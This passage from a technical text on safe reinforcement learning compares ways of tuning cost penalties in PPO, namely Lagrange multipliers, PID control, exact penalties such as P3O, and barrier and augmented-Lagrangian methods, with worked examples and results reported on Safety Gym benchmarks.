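The earlier example of a robot learning to steer shows how fast the weight β can rise. Driving is better than standing still only while β is less than the robot's reward divided by its cost. Before the robot can steer, it earns 5 units with 60 hazard steps, so β has to stay below 0.08. If it later earns 12 with 30 hazard steps, the limit rises to 0.4, and once it steers well, earning 20 with 10, the limit is 2. A final weight of 0.5 is therefore safe only near the end of training. A fixed schedule may reach 0.5 too soon, so it is better to raise β as the measured ratio of reward to cost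 rises, keeping it below that ratio.

With a schedule, the designer has to choose a starting weight and a rate of increase as well as a final weight, and the robot spends longer driving through hazards. If the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's predictions go out of date each time the weight changes, so the run needs a long final stretch at a constant weight. By then the policy may have settled on a narrow range of actions and be slow to discover detours. Bahrpeyma counts schedules as one of twelve families of changing reward and regards the relation between the speed of change and the stability of learning as unresolved.

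Roy and colleagues found that a penalty weight can ruin training if it keeps rising. They gave an agent an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The learned multiplier kept growing while the requirement was impossible, after which the critic's errors grew out of control and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the weights on reward and cost to add up to 1. A designer who raises a weight until the cost meets the limit risks the same failure if the limit cannot be met, so the weight needs a maximum.

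### Automated search

Because a larger weight never raises the cost of the optimal policy, a bisection search can find the right weight. Each round trains a policy with the weight at the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, then keeps the upper half if the cost is above the limit and the lower half if it is below. Starting from a thousandfold range, seven rounds leave an interval about 5 percent wide. With three seeds per round, that takes 21 runs, the same as the coarse grid in the budget above. However, the rounds have to run one after another, while all the runs of a grid can go at once. A single unlucky result can also make the search discard the half that contains the right weight. Running a few extra seeds whenever the cost is close to the limit reduces this risk.

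Bisection relies on PPO getting close to the optimal policy at each weight. If training gets stuck on a policy that stands still, the cost is near zero, so the search tries a smaller weight, even if the cause was the start of training rather than the weight. The search should therefore check the return as well as the cost.

Learning the multiplier within a run avoids repeated training but adds new settings to tune. According to the documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, designers often have to set the multiplier's initial value and learning rate by hand, and values that are too large can lead to low reward. Wolf and colleagues tried seven values for each of three settings of a competing method with a learned multiplier, and the best version still swung back and forth across the limit.

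### The harm done by tuning

On a real machine, all 54 runs in the budget would add unsafe events. If each run lasted only 100,000 steps, with a constant rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 throughout, it would produce 2,500 unsafe steps. The whole search would produce 135,000, even though the final policy might cause only a handful a day. The true total would probably be higher, because the search includes weights that are too small and every run starts with an untrained policy.

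Tuning in a simulator avoids most of this harm, but the resulting weight may not suit the real machine, where friction, sensor errors and the placement of hazards can change the trade-off. If some tuning must happen on the real machine, the designer can start with the largest weight, lower it between runs, and stop as the cost nears the limit, which skips the most dangerous runs. Starting each run from the previous policy also avoids repeating the early stage of training, when the robot is clumsy. But a robot trained at a large weight may have learned to stand still, and may keep doing so after the weight is lowered. Starting with a low weight and raising it makes exploration easier, but puts the most dangerous runs first.

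## What changes when the weight is adjusted during training?

PPO-Lagrangian replaces the fixed weight β with a multiplier λ, which rises while the robot's average cost is above a limit d and falls while it is below. The designer sets d directly. When Ray and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, it met the limit more or less reliably. But because λ keeps changing, the cost tends to swing above and below the limit, and the final policy can depend on when training stops.

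### One update of the multiplier

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and average the total cost of the episodes that finish.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η·(cost − d)).
3. Update the policy with PPO, using the advantage (A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ).
4. Discard the data and start again.

The number η is the multiplier's learning rate. Taking the maximum with zero stops λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for unsafe steps.

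Dividing by 1 + λ gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, the weights are 0.1 for reward and 0.9 for cost. The division limits the size of the update without changing the trade-off between reward and cost. It has no effect if the software standardizes the combined advantage afterwards, because standardizing cancels the common factor.

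With d = 25, η = 0.02 and λ starting at zero, four measured costs of 65, 45, 25 and 10 give:

| Measured cost | Cost − d | New λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | 0.8 | 56% | 44% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 25 | 0 | 1.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | −15 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |

### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier grows while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest when the cost falls to the limit of 25. In the earlier smooth example, where the best return at cost C was 6√C, the right weight for that limit was 0.6. If the multiplier has reached 1.2 by then, the best policy has a cost of about 6, so PPO keeps pushing the cost down after the robot has met the limit.

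The multiplier λ can fall only while the cost is below the limit of 25. If the next measured cost is also 10, λ falls to 0.6, the right value. But the cost is still below the limit, so λ keeps falling until the cost climbs back to 25. The penalty is then too weak, and the cost rises past the limit again.

A simplified model shows where the cycle comes from. Let e be the cost minus the limit. Suppose e falls at a rate a·(λ − λ*), where λ* is the right weight and a measures how quickly the policy responds, while λ rises at a rate η·e. Combining the two gives

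e″ = −a·η·e

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. Real training has some friction, because the policy's response weakens as it nears the best policy for the current λ, so the swings may die out. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot with slow settling in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In one of them, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

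The update rule also makes some excess cost unavoidable. If λ starts at zero and has to reach 0.6, the costs above the limit must add up to at least 0.6/0.02 = 30 over successive updates. If each update averages 20 episodes, those 30 units represent 600 unsafe steps beyond the allowance. A higher learning rate or a starting value closer to λ* reduces this number.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

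Engineers know the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, since λ depends on the accumulated sum of past errors. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard industrial controller, which gives PID control (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the recent increase in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to PPO-Lagrangian with K_I as the learning rate η.

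The proportional term responds to the current cost. The table below shows it for the same four costs, with K_P and K_I both set to 0.02.

| Measured cost | Integral part | Proportional part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 45 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The penalty is now stronger at the start, is already falling when the cost reaches the limit, and drops faster below it. In a real run, the stronger early penalty would also lower the cost sooner, so the integral part would not grow as large. In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction:

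e″ = −a·K_I·e − a·K_P·e′

A proportional term alone would leave the cost above the limit, because the term is zero when the cost equals d. With K_P = 0.02, λ would stay at 0.6 only if the cost stayed 30 units above d. The integral term removes this error because it keeps its value when Δ is zero.

The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the robot breaks the limit. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20, a K_D of 0.02 adds 0.2 to λ even though the cost is still below the limit of 25. The term is zero when the cost falls, so it never hinders an improvement in safety.

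Both added terms are sensitive to noise because each batch contains only a few complete episodes. Stooke and colleagues therefore fed them moving averages of the measurements and computed the derivative over 15 iterations.

### Results with PID control

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on four Safety Gym environments, averaging four runs per setting. They measured safety by adding up the cost above the limit throughout training.

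On a task in which the four-legged Doggo robot walks to goals, raising the learning rate of the ordinary multiplier made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. In a similar experiment with buttons, a rate of 0.1 made the multiplier swing between extremes, so much of the time the policy was learning almost entirely from reward or almost entirely from cost.

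Adding a proportional term damped most of the swings at moderate rates and kept the return high. It also reduced the total excess cost in all four environments for K_I below 0.1, so the choice of K_I matters less. In further tests, the derivative term prevented overshoot. When Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, the derivative term also slowed the cost's rise towards the new limit.

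Later comparisons are less favorable. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier in experiments based on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task with the Car robot, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1 percent of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without. None of the multiplier methods converged on a robot-arm task.

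*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, another rule from engineering. The paper reports a faster response and better compliance with the limit at competitive reward, but this rule also has gains to set.

### Removing the reward scale

Since the right λ grows in proportion to the reward, a designer who multiplies every reward by 10 must also multiply the starting value and all three gains by 10 to get the same training behavior. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost part of the policy's gradient:

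gradient = (1 − u)·G_r − u·(‖G_r‖/‖G_c‖)·G_c, with u = λ/(1 + λ)

G_r and G_c are the directions in which the network's parameters would change to raise reward and cost, respectively, and ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length. At λ = 1, reward and cost now have equal influence on the update, whatever their units.

Rescaling by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length should also bring the right multiplier close to 1. At the best policy that just meets the limit, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient, so this ratio is already λ* and the rescaled multiplier only needs to be 1. On a navigation task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the training curves were nearly identical with rescaling and very different without it.

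### What is left to tune

An adjustable multiplier has its own settings, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark that extends Safety Gym, describes what happens when they are wrong. The table combines the paper's guidance with effects derived from the update rule.

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | The robot is slow to explore safe behavior | The robot may not learn the task |
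| Learning rate η, or K_I | The penalty arrives late | λ swings widely and may not settle |
| Proportional gain K_P | λ responds slowly | λ oscillates |
| Derivative gain K_D | λ reacts too late to rising costs | λ reacts to noise |
| Maximum λ | The penalty may never be strong enough | λ can run away if no policy meets the limit |

Stooke and colleagues found that faster learning rates reduced the swings in cost, whereas *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that they cause oscillation. Both can be right, since the fastest setting Stooke and colleagues tested kept the cost steady but made the multiplier fluctuate wildly.

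Published learning rates for λ are hard to transfer to a different setup because a suitable rate depends on the units of reward and cost and on how often the software updates λ. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses 0.00001 with algorithms that reuse old data, while Spoor and colleagues use 0.035 with PPO. The 2022 paper also finds that results are sensitive to the rate, especially for a method whose network predicts a separate multiplier for each state.

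For a single constraint, tuning these settings may still take less work than tuning β, because an integral term can correct a poor starting value during the run, which a fixed weight doesn't allow. In the HASARD results described earlier, PID control stayed much closer to the limits than a single fixed weight did.

### Learned multipliers against a sweep of fixed ones

Comparing a learned multiplier with one arbitrary fixed weight isn't very informative, since the fixed weight may be a bad choice. Spoor and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2025. They trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, including zero, on each of four navigation tasks with the Point robot, using ten seeds per value and 10 million steps per run. They took the best fixed weight to be the one at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit of 25, and compared it with the ordinary learned multiplier.

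The learned multiplier matched the best fixed weight on the two simpler tasks, driving in a circle and reaching goals, and achieved a higher return on the button and box-pushing tasks. The sweep over fixed weights took 2.5 billion steps per task, while ten runs with a learned multiplier took 100 million.

The training curves suggest why adjusting the weight during training can beat the best fixed weight. With the best fixed weight, return rose gradually and the robot stayed comparatively cautious. With the learned multiplier, which started at 0.001, the robot first learned to earn reward and only later came back within the limit. This resembles the rising schedules described earlier, so part of the advantage may come from starting low, and a schedule set in advance might provide the same benefit. Starting low also means more unsafe steps early in training, which would matter on a real machine.

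Spoor and colleagues then used six seeds to compare the ordinary update with PI control, which leaves out the derivative term. Each cell below gives the best return within the limit, then the share of time steps after the run first reached the limit at which the cost was above it.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PI control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 / 44.7% | 47.82 / 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 / 47.3% | Never reached the limit |
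| Button | 5.23 / 24.4% | 4.17 / 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 / 20.8% | 3.63 / 2.2% |

On the first two tasks, the cost under the ordinary multiplier was above the limit nearly half the time, about as often as if it had swung regularly around the limit. PI control made λ steadier on every task but reduced violations on only two.

The failure on the goal task may have more to do with the chosen gains than with PI control. Both gains were 0.0001, so a cost that stayed 30 units above the limit would raise the integral part by only 0.003 per update. At 20,000 steps per update, λ would take almost 7 million steps to rise by 1. Spoor and colleagues tried only these gains and acknowledge that others might work better.

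A later version of the study covers eight tasks, four of them with walking or running robots, and gives the best fixed multiplier at two cost limits.

| Task | Stricter limit | Best λ | Looser limit | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 25 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 25 | 4.33 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
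| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

The stricter limit needed a larger multiplier on every task, as theory predicts. These runs already used a scaling factor on the gradient to remove differences in reward scale, but the best multipliers at a limit of 25 still range from 0.73 to 4.33. With rescaling, 1 is therefore a reasonable starting value but not the right weight for every task. The scaling factor also changes during training, so a constant λ in these runs isn't quite the same as a constant β.

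In the four original tasks, return rose almost in a straight line with cost. As the three-behavior example showed, fixed weights work worst on this kind of trade-off, because policies with very different costs score nearly the same. The same near-tie occurs with a learned multiplier, but the multiplier can adjust when the cost drifts. The difference between the two methods might be smaller on tasks with a more curved trade-off.

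### A limit of zero

If d is zero, the update becomes λ + η·cost. Cost is never negative, so λ can never fall, even if it has grown too large. Poor driving early in training therefore raises the penalty for the rest of the run.

Even an ever-growing penalty may not eliminate violations. In the Safety Gym experiments in *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but with a limit of zero it still had some violations after training had converged. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues that recalculates its weight at every update, also still had violations with a limit of zero.

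The division by 1 + λ explains part of this. Raising λ from 50 to 100 only changes the weight on cost from 98 to 99 percent, so further increases hardly affect the policy. Rare violations also provide little to learn from. If the robot enters a hazard in one episode out of 50, about two-thirds of batches of 20 episodes contain no violation. In those batches, λ doesn't change and the cost critic trains only on zeros.

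He et al. tried setting the limit below zero, which makes λ rise even when there are no violations. A limit of −1 eliminated violations with CPO but greatly reduced its return, and it made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. They then changed the cost function, adding a penalty for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. Unlike the potential-based shaping described earlier, this penalty isn't reversed when the robot moves away, so it doesn't cancel over a complete pass. With the penalty, PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory return, but CPO's return fell sharply.

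Since their hand-designed costs didn't work for both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. A small network with 41 parameters produced an extra cost, which they added to the original. They started with 50 random versions of the network, trained both algorithms with each, kept the safest tenth, altered those at random and repeated. They report that the resulting cost led to zero violations at comparable return, including with other robots, tasks and obstacles. But each round of 50 candidates takes 100 training runs, far more than the budget for tuning β given earlier. And even after 100 test episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

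*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) moves the safety requirement from the policy to a trajectory optimizer. The policy only picks a subgoal, such as a point to drive towards. The optimizer then plans a path to it that respects the safety constraints, and a third module chooses the motor commands to follow the path. The method no longer depends on a multiplier to keep the robot out of hazards, but the optimizer needs the hazards' locations, and the robot has to follow the path accurately.

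He and colleagues point out that an average cost of exactly zero means no episode contains an unsafe step, so here the average-cost constraint is equivalent to the hard constraint. This is also the case in which a large enough fixed penalty can, in theory, replace the constraint. If the software caps λ at 100 and violations continue until λ reaches the cap, PPO-Lagrangian becomes fixed-penalty PPO with a weight of 100.

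### The average policy and the last one

Much of the theory behind learned multipliers concerns the average over all the policies in a run. Part of the guarantee follows directly from the update rule. Each update raises λ by at least η·(cost − d), or lowers it by no more than that formula allows, so after T updates

average cost − d ≤ (λ_final − λ_start)/(η·T)

If λ has risen from 0 to 4 over 500 updates with η = 0.02, the average measured cost over those updates is at most 0.4 above the limit. This bound shrinks as training continues, provided λ stays bounded. It holds however much the cost fluctuates, but no longer holds once λ hits a cap.

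If each update found the best policy for the current multiplier λ, and λ started at zero, the average return would fall short of the constrained optimum by at most η/2 times the average squared difference between cost and limit, where η is the multiplier's step size. PPO doesn't find the best policy at each update, so in practice this bound is only a guide.

The designer may not have any single policy that achieves these averages. In the earlier three-behavior example, the cautious policy had a cost of 5, the bold one had a cost of 45, and the two tied at a weight of 0.5. Suppose the robot always adopts the best behavior for the current λ. At λ = 0.3 it is bold, so with η = 0.02 the multiplier rises to 0.7. The robot then becomes cautious, and the multiplier falls back to 0.3. As this cycle repeats, the average cost is 25 and the average return is 20, the best possible. But whenever training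 stops, the final policy is either well over the limit or far too cautious. To get the average, the designer would have to save both policies and draw one at random before each episode.

Proofs that the policy itself converges usually require the multiplier λ to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. PPO also improves the policy only partially at each update, so λ can drift away from the right value even if it starts there.

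Newer algorithms have guarantees for the last policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) presents two. One adds a regularization term that damps the oscillation but slightly lowers the reward. The other, an "optimistic" method, showed almost no oscillation and earned the highest reward of the four methods compared. An ordinary method was still oscillating at the end of the same experiment, and its last policy broke the constraint. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) still describes finding a good randomized policy efficiently as a central challenge. The guarantees apply to particular update rules and don't carry over to PPO-Lagrangian with neural networks and noisy cost estimates.

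With PPO, a designer can save policies throughout training and choose one afterwards. Spoor and colleagues suggest using the policy that performed best, since training with a learned multiplier approaches the limit only gradually and is not meant to keep every intermediate policy safe. But a policy chosen from hundreds may have met the limit by luck in a small batch of episodes, so it needs a fresh test before use.

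## Can a different penalty function remove the tuning?

Fixed-penalty PPO penalizes every unit of cost, even when the robot is well within its limit. Another kind of penalty applies only to average cost above the limit d, and subtracts κ units of reward per unit of excess. A policy that meets the limit incurs no penalty, so a large κ doesn't discourage permitted behavior. In theory, the designer then needs only a large enough κ, not one exact value. In practice, too large a κ makes training noisy and the policy overcautious, and the later variants add their own settings.

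### Charging only for the excess

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built this penalty into PPO. Their method, P3O, maximizes

L_R − κ·max(0, L_C)

L_R is PPO's usual clipped objective, computed from reward advantages. L_C estimates how far the updated policy will exceed the limit:

L_C = average over t of max( wₜ·A_c , clip(wₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_c ) + (1−γ)·(C_old − d)

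C_old is the discounted cost of the policy that collected the batch, and the factor 1−γ puts the excess on the same per-step scale as the advantages. PPO uses the smaller of two products for reward, and P3O uses the larger for cost, so both use the more pessimistic estimate.

If γ is 0.99, the discounted cost is 6.5 and the discounted limit is 2.5, the last term is 0.04. At the start of the update, every ratio wₜ is 1 and the cost advantages average about zero, so L_C is 0.04 and the penalty is active. The update direction is the same as with separate advantages and a fixed weight of κ. If the update makes costly actions rare enough to bring the first term down to −0.04, the penalty switches off and the update depends only on the reward.

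P3O averages over the batch before it applies the maximum, so a designer can't get the same effect by editing the reward at each step. P3O limits only average cost, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as hard constraint satisfaction.

The earlier three-behavior example shows what changes. The last three columns give return minus κ times the average cost above 25.

| Behavior | Return | Cost | κ = 0.3 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 5 |
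|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | 18 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Half cautious, half bold | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% cautious, 60% bold | 22 | 29 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 2 |
| Bold | 30 | 45 | 24 | 16 | −70 |

With the new penalty, the half-and-half mixture scores highest at any κ above 0.5, and it is also the best policy under the constraint. With the fixed penalty, the highest-scoring policy only switched from bold to cautious at κ = 0.5. The new penalty also solves the monitoring task, which no fixed weighting could. If the agent is penalized by κ for each unit of time it falls short in either region, equal thirds is the only optimal policy at any κ above 1.

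### The exactness theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that if κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier λ*, the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. Optimization theorists call such a penalty exact. With R* for the best return within the limit, the main step of the proof is a chain of inequalities that holds for every policy:

R − κ·max(0, C − d) ≤ R − λ*·max(0, C − d) ≤ R − λ*·(C − d) ≤ R*

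The first inequality holds because κ is at least λ*, the second because max(0, C − d) is never smaller than C − d, and the third because there is no duality gap. The best constrained policy incurs no penalty and scores R*, so no other policy can score higher.

The theorem should require κ to be strictly larger than λ*, because equality allows ties. At κ = λ* = 0.5, the bold policy scores 30 − 0.5·20 = 20, the same as the best mixture, although its cost is 45.

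With several constraints, κ only has to exceed the largest multiplier, so one number can replace a combination of weights. This could avoid searches like the 343 training runs described earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested a single κ with two limits, 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. The robot met both by the end of training, but when they enforced only one limit, it exceeded the other.

The theorem relies on several conditions that PPO doesn't meet. One is a zero duality gap, which a neural network can't guarantee. Suppose the robot must stick to one behavior, so that medium is its best permitted choice. The dual problem still gives λ* = 0.5, but at κ = 0.55 bold scores 19 and medium 18. The penalty works only when κ is above 0.6, so a κ that satisfies the theorem's inequality can still be too small.

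The theorem also assumes exact advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy will visit. PPO has only estimated advantages and the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues bound the error from using the old states by

(1 + κm) · γ·E·√(2δ) / (1−γ)

where m is the number of constraints, δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies, and E is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With one constraint, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and their κ of 20, the bound is about 294·E, compared with 28·E at κ = 1. These are worst cases, but they show why κ shouldn't be needlessly large. The bound also leaves out errors in the critics' predictions, which κ multiplies as well.

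### How a large factor affects noisy updates

Near the limit, a batch may show a violation when the policy is safe, or show none when it is unsafe, so P3O's penalty is on in some updates and off in others. A simple model assumes that the policy settles where the average push from the penalty balances the push from reward. In the three-behavior example, this requires an average penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost, so the penalty must be on in a fraction 0.5/κ of updates.

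If the measured cost of a batch has a standard deviation of 3 around its true value, the model gives:

| κ | Updates with the penalty on | Average cost | Return | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 21.2 | 18.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 19.1 | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 17.3 | 16.1 | 7.1 |

A larger κ keeps the policy further below the limit but slightly lowers its return. It also replaces frequent small corrections with rare large ones, though the average correction stays the same. PPO's clipping and early stopping soften the large corrections, and bigger batches reduce the noise, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Still, a fivefold error in κ does much less harm here than it can with a fixed weight on all cost.

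### P3O in experiments and in code

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, which first finds an improved policy within the cost limit and then fits the network to it. The two tasks were a version of Achiam and colleagues' Ant circle and one in which the Point robot had to gather apples without touching bombs. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost, over five seeds.

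| Task (limit) | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant circle (50) | 253.9 / 46.2 | 189.8 / 27.7 | 214.5 / 57.7 | 232.1 / 34.5 |
| Point gather (0.5) | 4.57 / 0.51 | 3.49 / 0.48 | 3.11 / 0.73 | 3.14 / 0.51 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks, with costs close to the limits. But PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the circle task was little more than half the limit, which suggests that its multiplier was too high for much of the run. Zhang and colleagues list one starting value and one learning rate for that multiplier, and warn that a poor choice of either can be catastrophic. For their own method, they tested several values of κ and found stable results over a wide range. Part of P3O's lead may therefore come from better settings.

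They used κ = 20 and rescaled advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which they say lets one value of κ work across tasks. Rescaling changes the effective κ during training, just as it changes a fixed weight, but the drift does less harm here as long as κ stays above the threshold.

The pseudocode in the P3O paper gives a second option, multiplying κ by a constant at every step of the policy update until it reaches a maximum. Tomilin and colleagues, who independently tested the P3O in CRAX, also describe it as raising the coefficient when the policy violates the constraint. The theorem covers a fixed κ, so it doesn't apply to the updates before κ passes the multiplier. A rising κ also requires choosing a starting value, a growth rate and a maximum.

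The P3O code in OmniSafe reads κ from a settings file and keeps it fixed. Unlike the paper's version, it doesn't clip the cost term, and it adds the full excess in episode cost without multiplying it by 1−γ. If the robot is 40 units over the limit, the advantage term is usually far too small to offset the excess, so the penalty stays on for the entire batch. Without clipping, a costly action can also keep losing probability after its ratio falls below 0.8. A κ that works in one version may therefore not work in another.

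### Barriers and squared penalties

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu published in 2020, penalizes a policy as it approaches the limit. It adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, which in simplified form becomes

R + b·log(d − C)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as C approaches d. In the three-behavior example, the best mixture has a cost of 23 at b = 1 and 24.8 at b = 0.1. The optimum reaches the limit only as b approaches zero, and by then the barrier is very steep close to the limit.

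The barrier also needs a policy that already meets the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. If the limit is 25 steps per episode in hazards and an untrained robot spends 60, the objective can't be computed. The designer has to find a safe starting policy or train with another objective first.

A squared penalty on the excess works from any starting policy and pushes harder against larger violations. But its slope is zero at the limit, so the best policy always exceeds the limit slightly. With a penalty of (q/2)·(C − 25)² above the limit, the best mixture in the example has a cost of 30 at q = 0.1 and 25.5 at q = 1.

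Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, combined the linear and squared penalties. For a normalized excess x, their method (EPO) uses

αx + (1 − α)x²

The value of α is 1 when x is at most 0.5, drops to 0.5 when x is between 0.5 and 1, and is 0 above that. Close to the limit, the penalty has the constant slope that an exact penalty needs. Beyond x = 1, the slope is at least twice as steep. Two networks learn to predict the linear and squared excess, but the designer still chooses the regions, the values of α and an overall penalty factor.

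In practice, EPO replaces max(0, x) with the smooth function log(1 + eˣ) so that the gradient doesn't change abruptly at the limit. This function equals 0.69 at x = 0 and still has a positive slope when x is negative, so EPO also penalizes policies that meet the limit.

Gao and colleagues tested EPO on four navigation and four running tasks, with three seeds and a cost limit of 25. On navigation tasks where the untrained robot started far above the limit, EPO reduced the cost faster than P3O. IPO tended to learn overly cautious policies and struggled to reach the limit from an unsafe start. On Half-cheetah and Humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than EPO, but its cost swung widely. The combined penalty beat either part alone on the one task where Gao and colleagues compared them. Three seeds are few for ranking methods whose results vary so much between runs.

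### Rewarding a safety margin

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties should start to act before a policy breaks the limit. Their method, IP3O, replaces P3O's max(0, x) with

x if x ≥ 0, and α·(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

Here x is the estimated cost minus the limit. The function is negative below the limit, so the policy receives a bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at κ·α, so it does not keep growing as the policy becomes more cautious.

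Hazra and colleagues state that the solution matches the constrained solution when κ is at least λ*. The bonus makes this impossible in general. With their κ of 20 and an α of 0.5, the best mixture in the three-behavior example has a cost of 23.2 and a return of 19.1, although a return of 20 was available at a cost of 25. Their proof assumes that the bonus below the limit is at most λ* times the distance to the limit, but just below the limit the bonus is about κ times that distance. They acknowledge in a supplement that the penalty still affects the policy below the limit and can reduce the best achievable reward.

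The margin can still be useful because measured costs are noisy. In the example, it equals α·ln(κ/λ*), so at α = 0.5, raising κ tenfold lowers the cost by only another 1.15. The margin is much more sensitive to α, rising from 0.4 at α = 0.1 to 3.7 at α = 1. The designer therefore mostly has to choose α instead of κ. Lowering d in P3O could also create a margin.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on running, navigation and circling tasks from three benchmark suites, all with a limit of 25. They compared it with plain PPO and eight other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, CPO, IPO and P3O. Each run lasted 2.5 million steps, a quarter of the number Ray and colleagues used for the wheeled robots in Safety Gym.

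IP3O had the lowest overall violations in two of the suites and came close to the best in the third, Safety Gymnasium. The paper plots the results as curves but gives no table of scores or number of seeds, so it is hard to judge how much of the differences is due to chance. FOCOPS earned more reward than IP3O on Ant and Half-cheetah but exceeded the limit.

Hazra and colleagues also tuned α separately for each suite, using 0.5 for running, 0.1 for Safety Gymnasium and 1.0 for the third, but they don't report a similar adjustment for the other methods, which they adapted from OmniSafe. When they varied α on Half-cheetah and Humanoid, 0.1 gave more reward but frequent violations. The agents kept to the limit best at 0.5, and larger values improved safety little further. In another test on two navigation tasks, IP3O adapted to several cost limits.

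### Adding a quadratic term to a multiplier

An augmented Lagrangian combines a learned multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use the objective

R − λ·(C − d) − (q/2)·max(0, C − d)²

When the cost C is above the limit d, this penalty increases by λ + q·(C − d) per unit of cost. The quadratic term therefore acts like the proportional term in PID control, but only while the cost is too high. Once λ is right, q no longer has to be very large to keep the policy near the limit.

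An earlier version, augmented PPO (APPO, 2023), uses slack variables to turn the limit into an equality and updates the multiplier during the passes over each batch. In tests by Gao and colleagues, APPO had smaller cost swings than PPO-Lagrangian but lower returns on the running tasks, and it was sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. PPO-EAL omits the slack variables and updates the multiplier once per batch.

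A variant called PPO-EAL-m also adds k·(C − C_previous) to λ at each update, which Ding and colleagues call momentum. Unless λ hits zero along the way, the intermediate costs cancel over many updates, leaving k times the difference between the current and starting costs. This is a proportional term, so the variant is similar to the PI control described earlier.

Ding and colleagues' theorem requires q to be above some finite threshold and λ to be close to its optimal value, and it guarantees only that a feasible stationary point is a local solution. In their experiments, they set q equal to the multiplier's learning rate and describe the result as approximately exact. The policy update, as printed, squares the clipped cost advantage without adding the current excess over the limit. If the code follows this formula, the quadratic term discourages increases in cost since the last batch, whether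 or not the policy is above the limit.

### Tests of PPO-EAL

Ding and colleagues compared their method with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and APPO on a simulated cart-pole, a cart with a double pendulum, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. For the four-legged robot, they limited the share of samples in which a joint exceeded a threshold, with separate limits for position, speed and torque.

| Method | Position (limit 1%) | Speed (limit 0.1%) | Torque (limit 0.005%) | Reward |
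|---|---|---|---|---|
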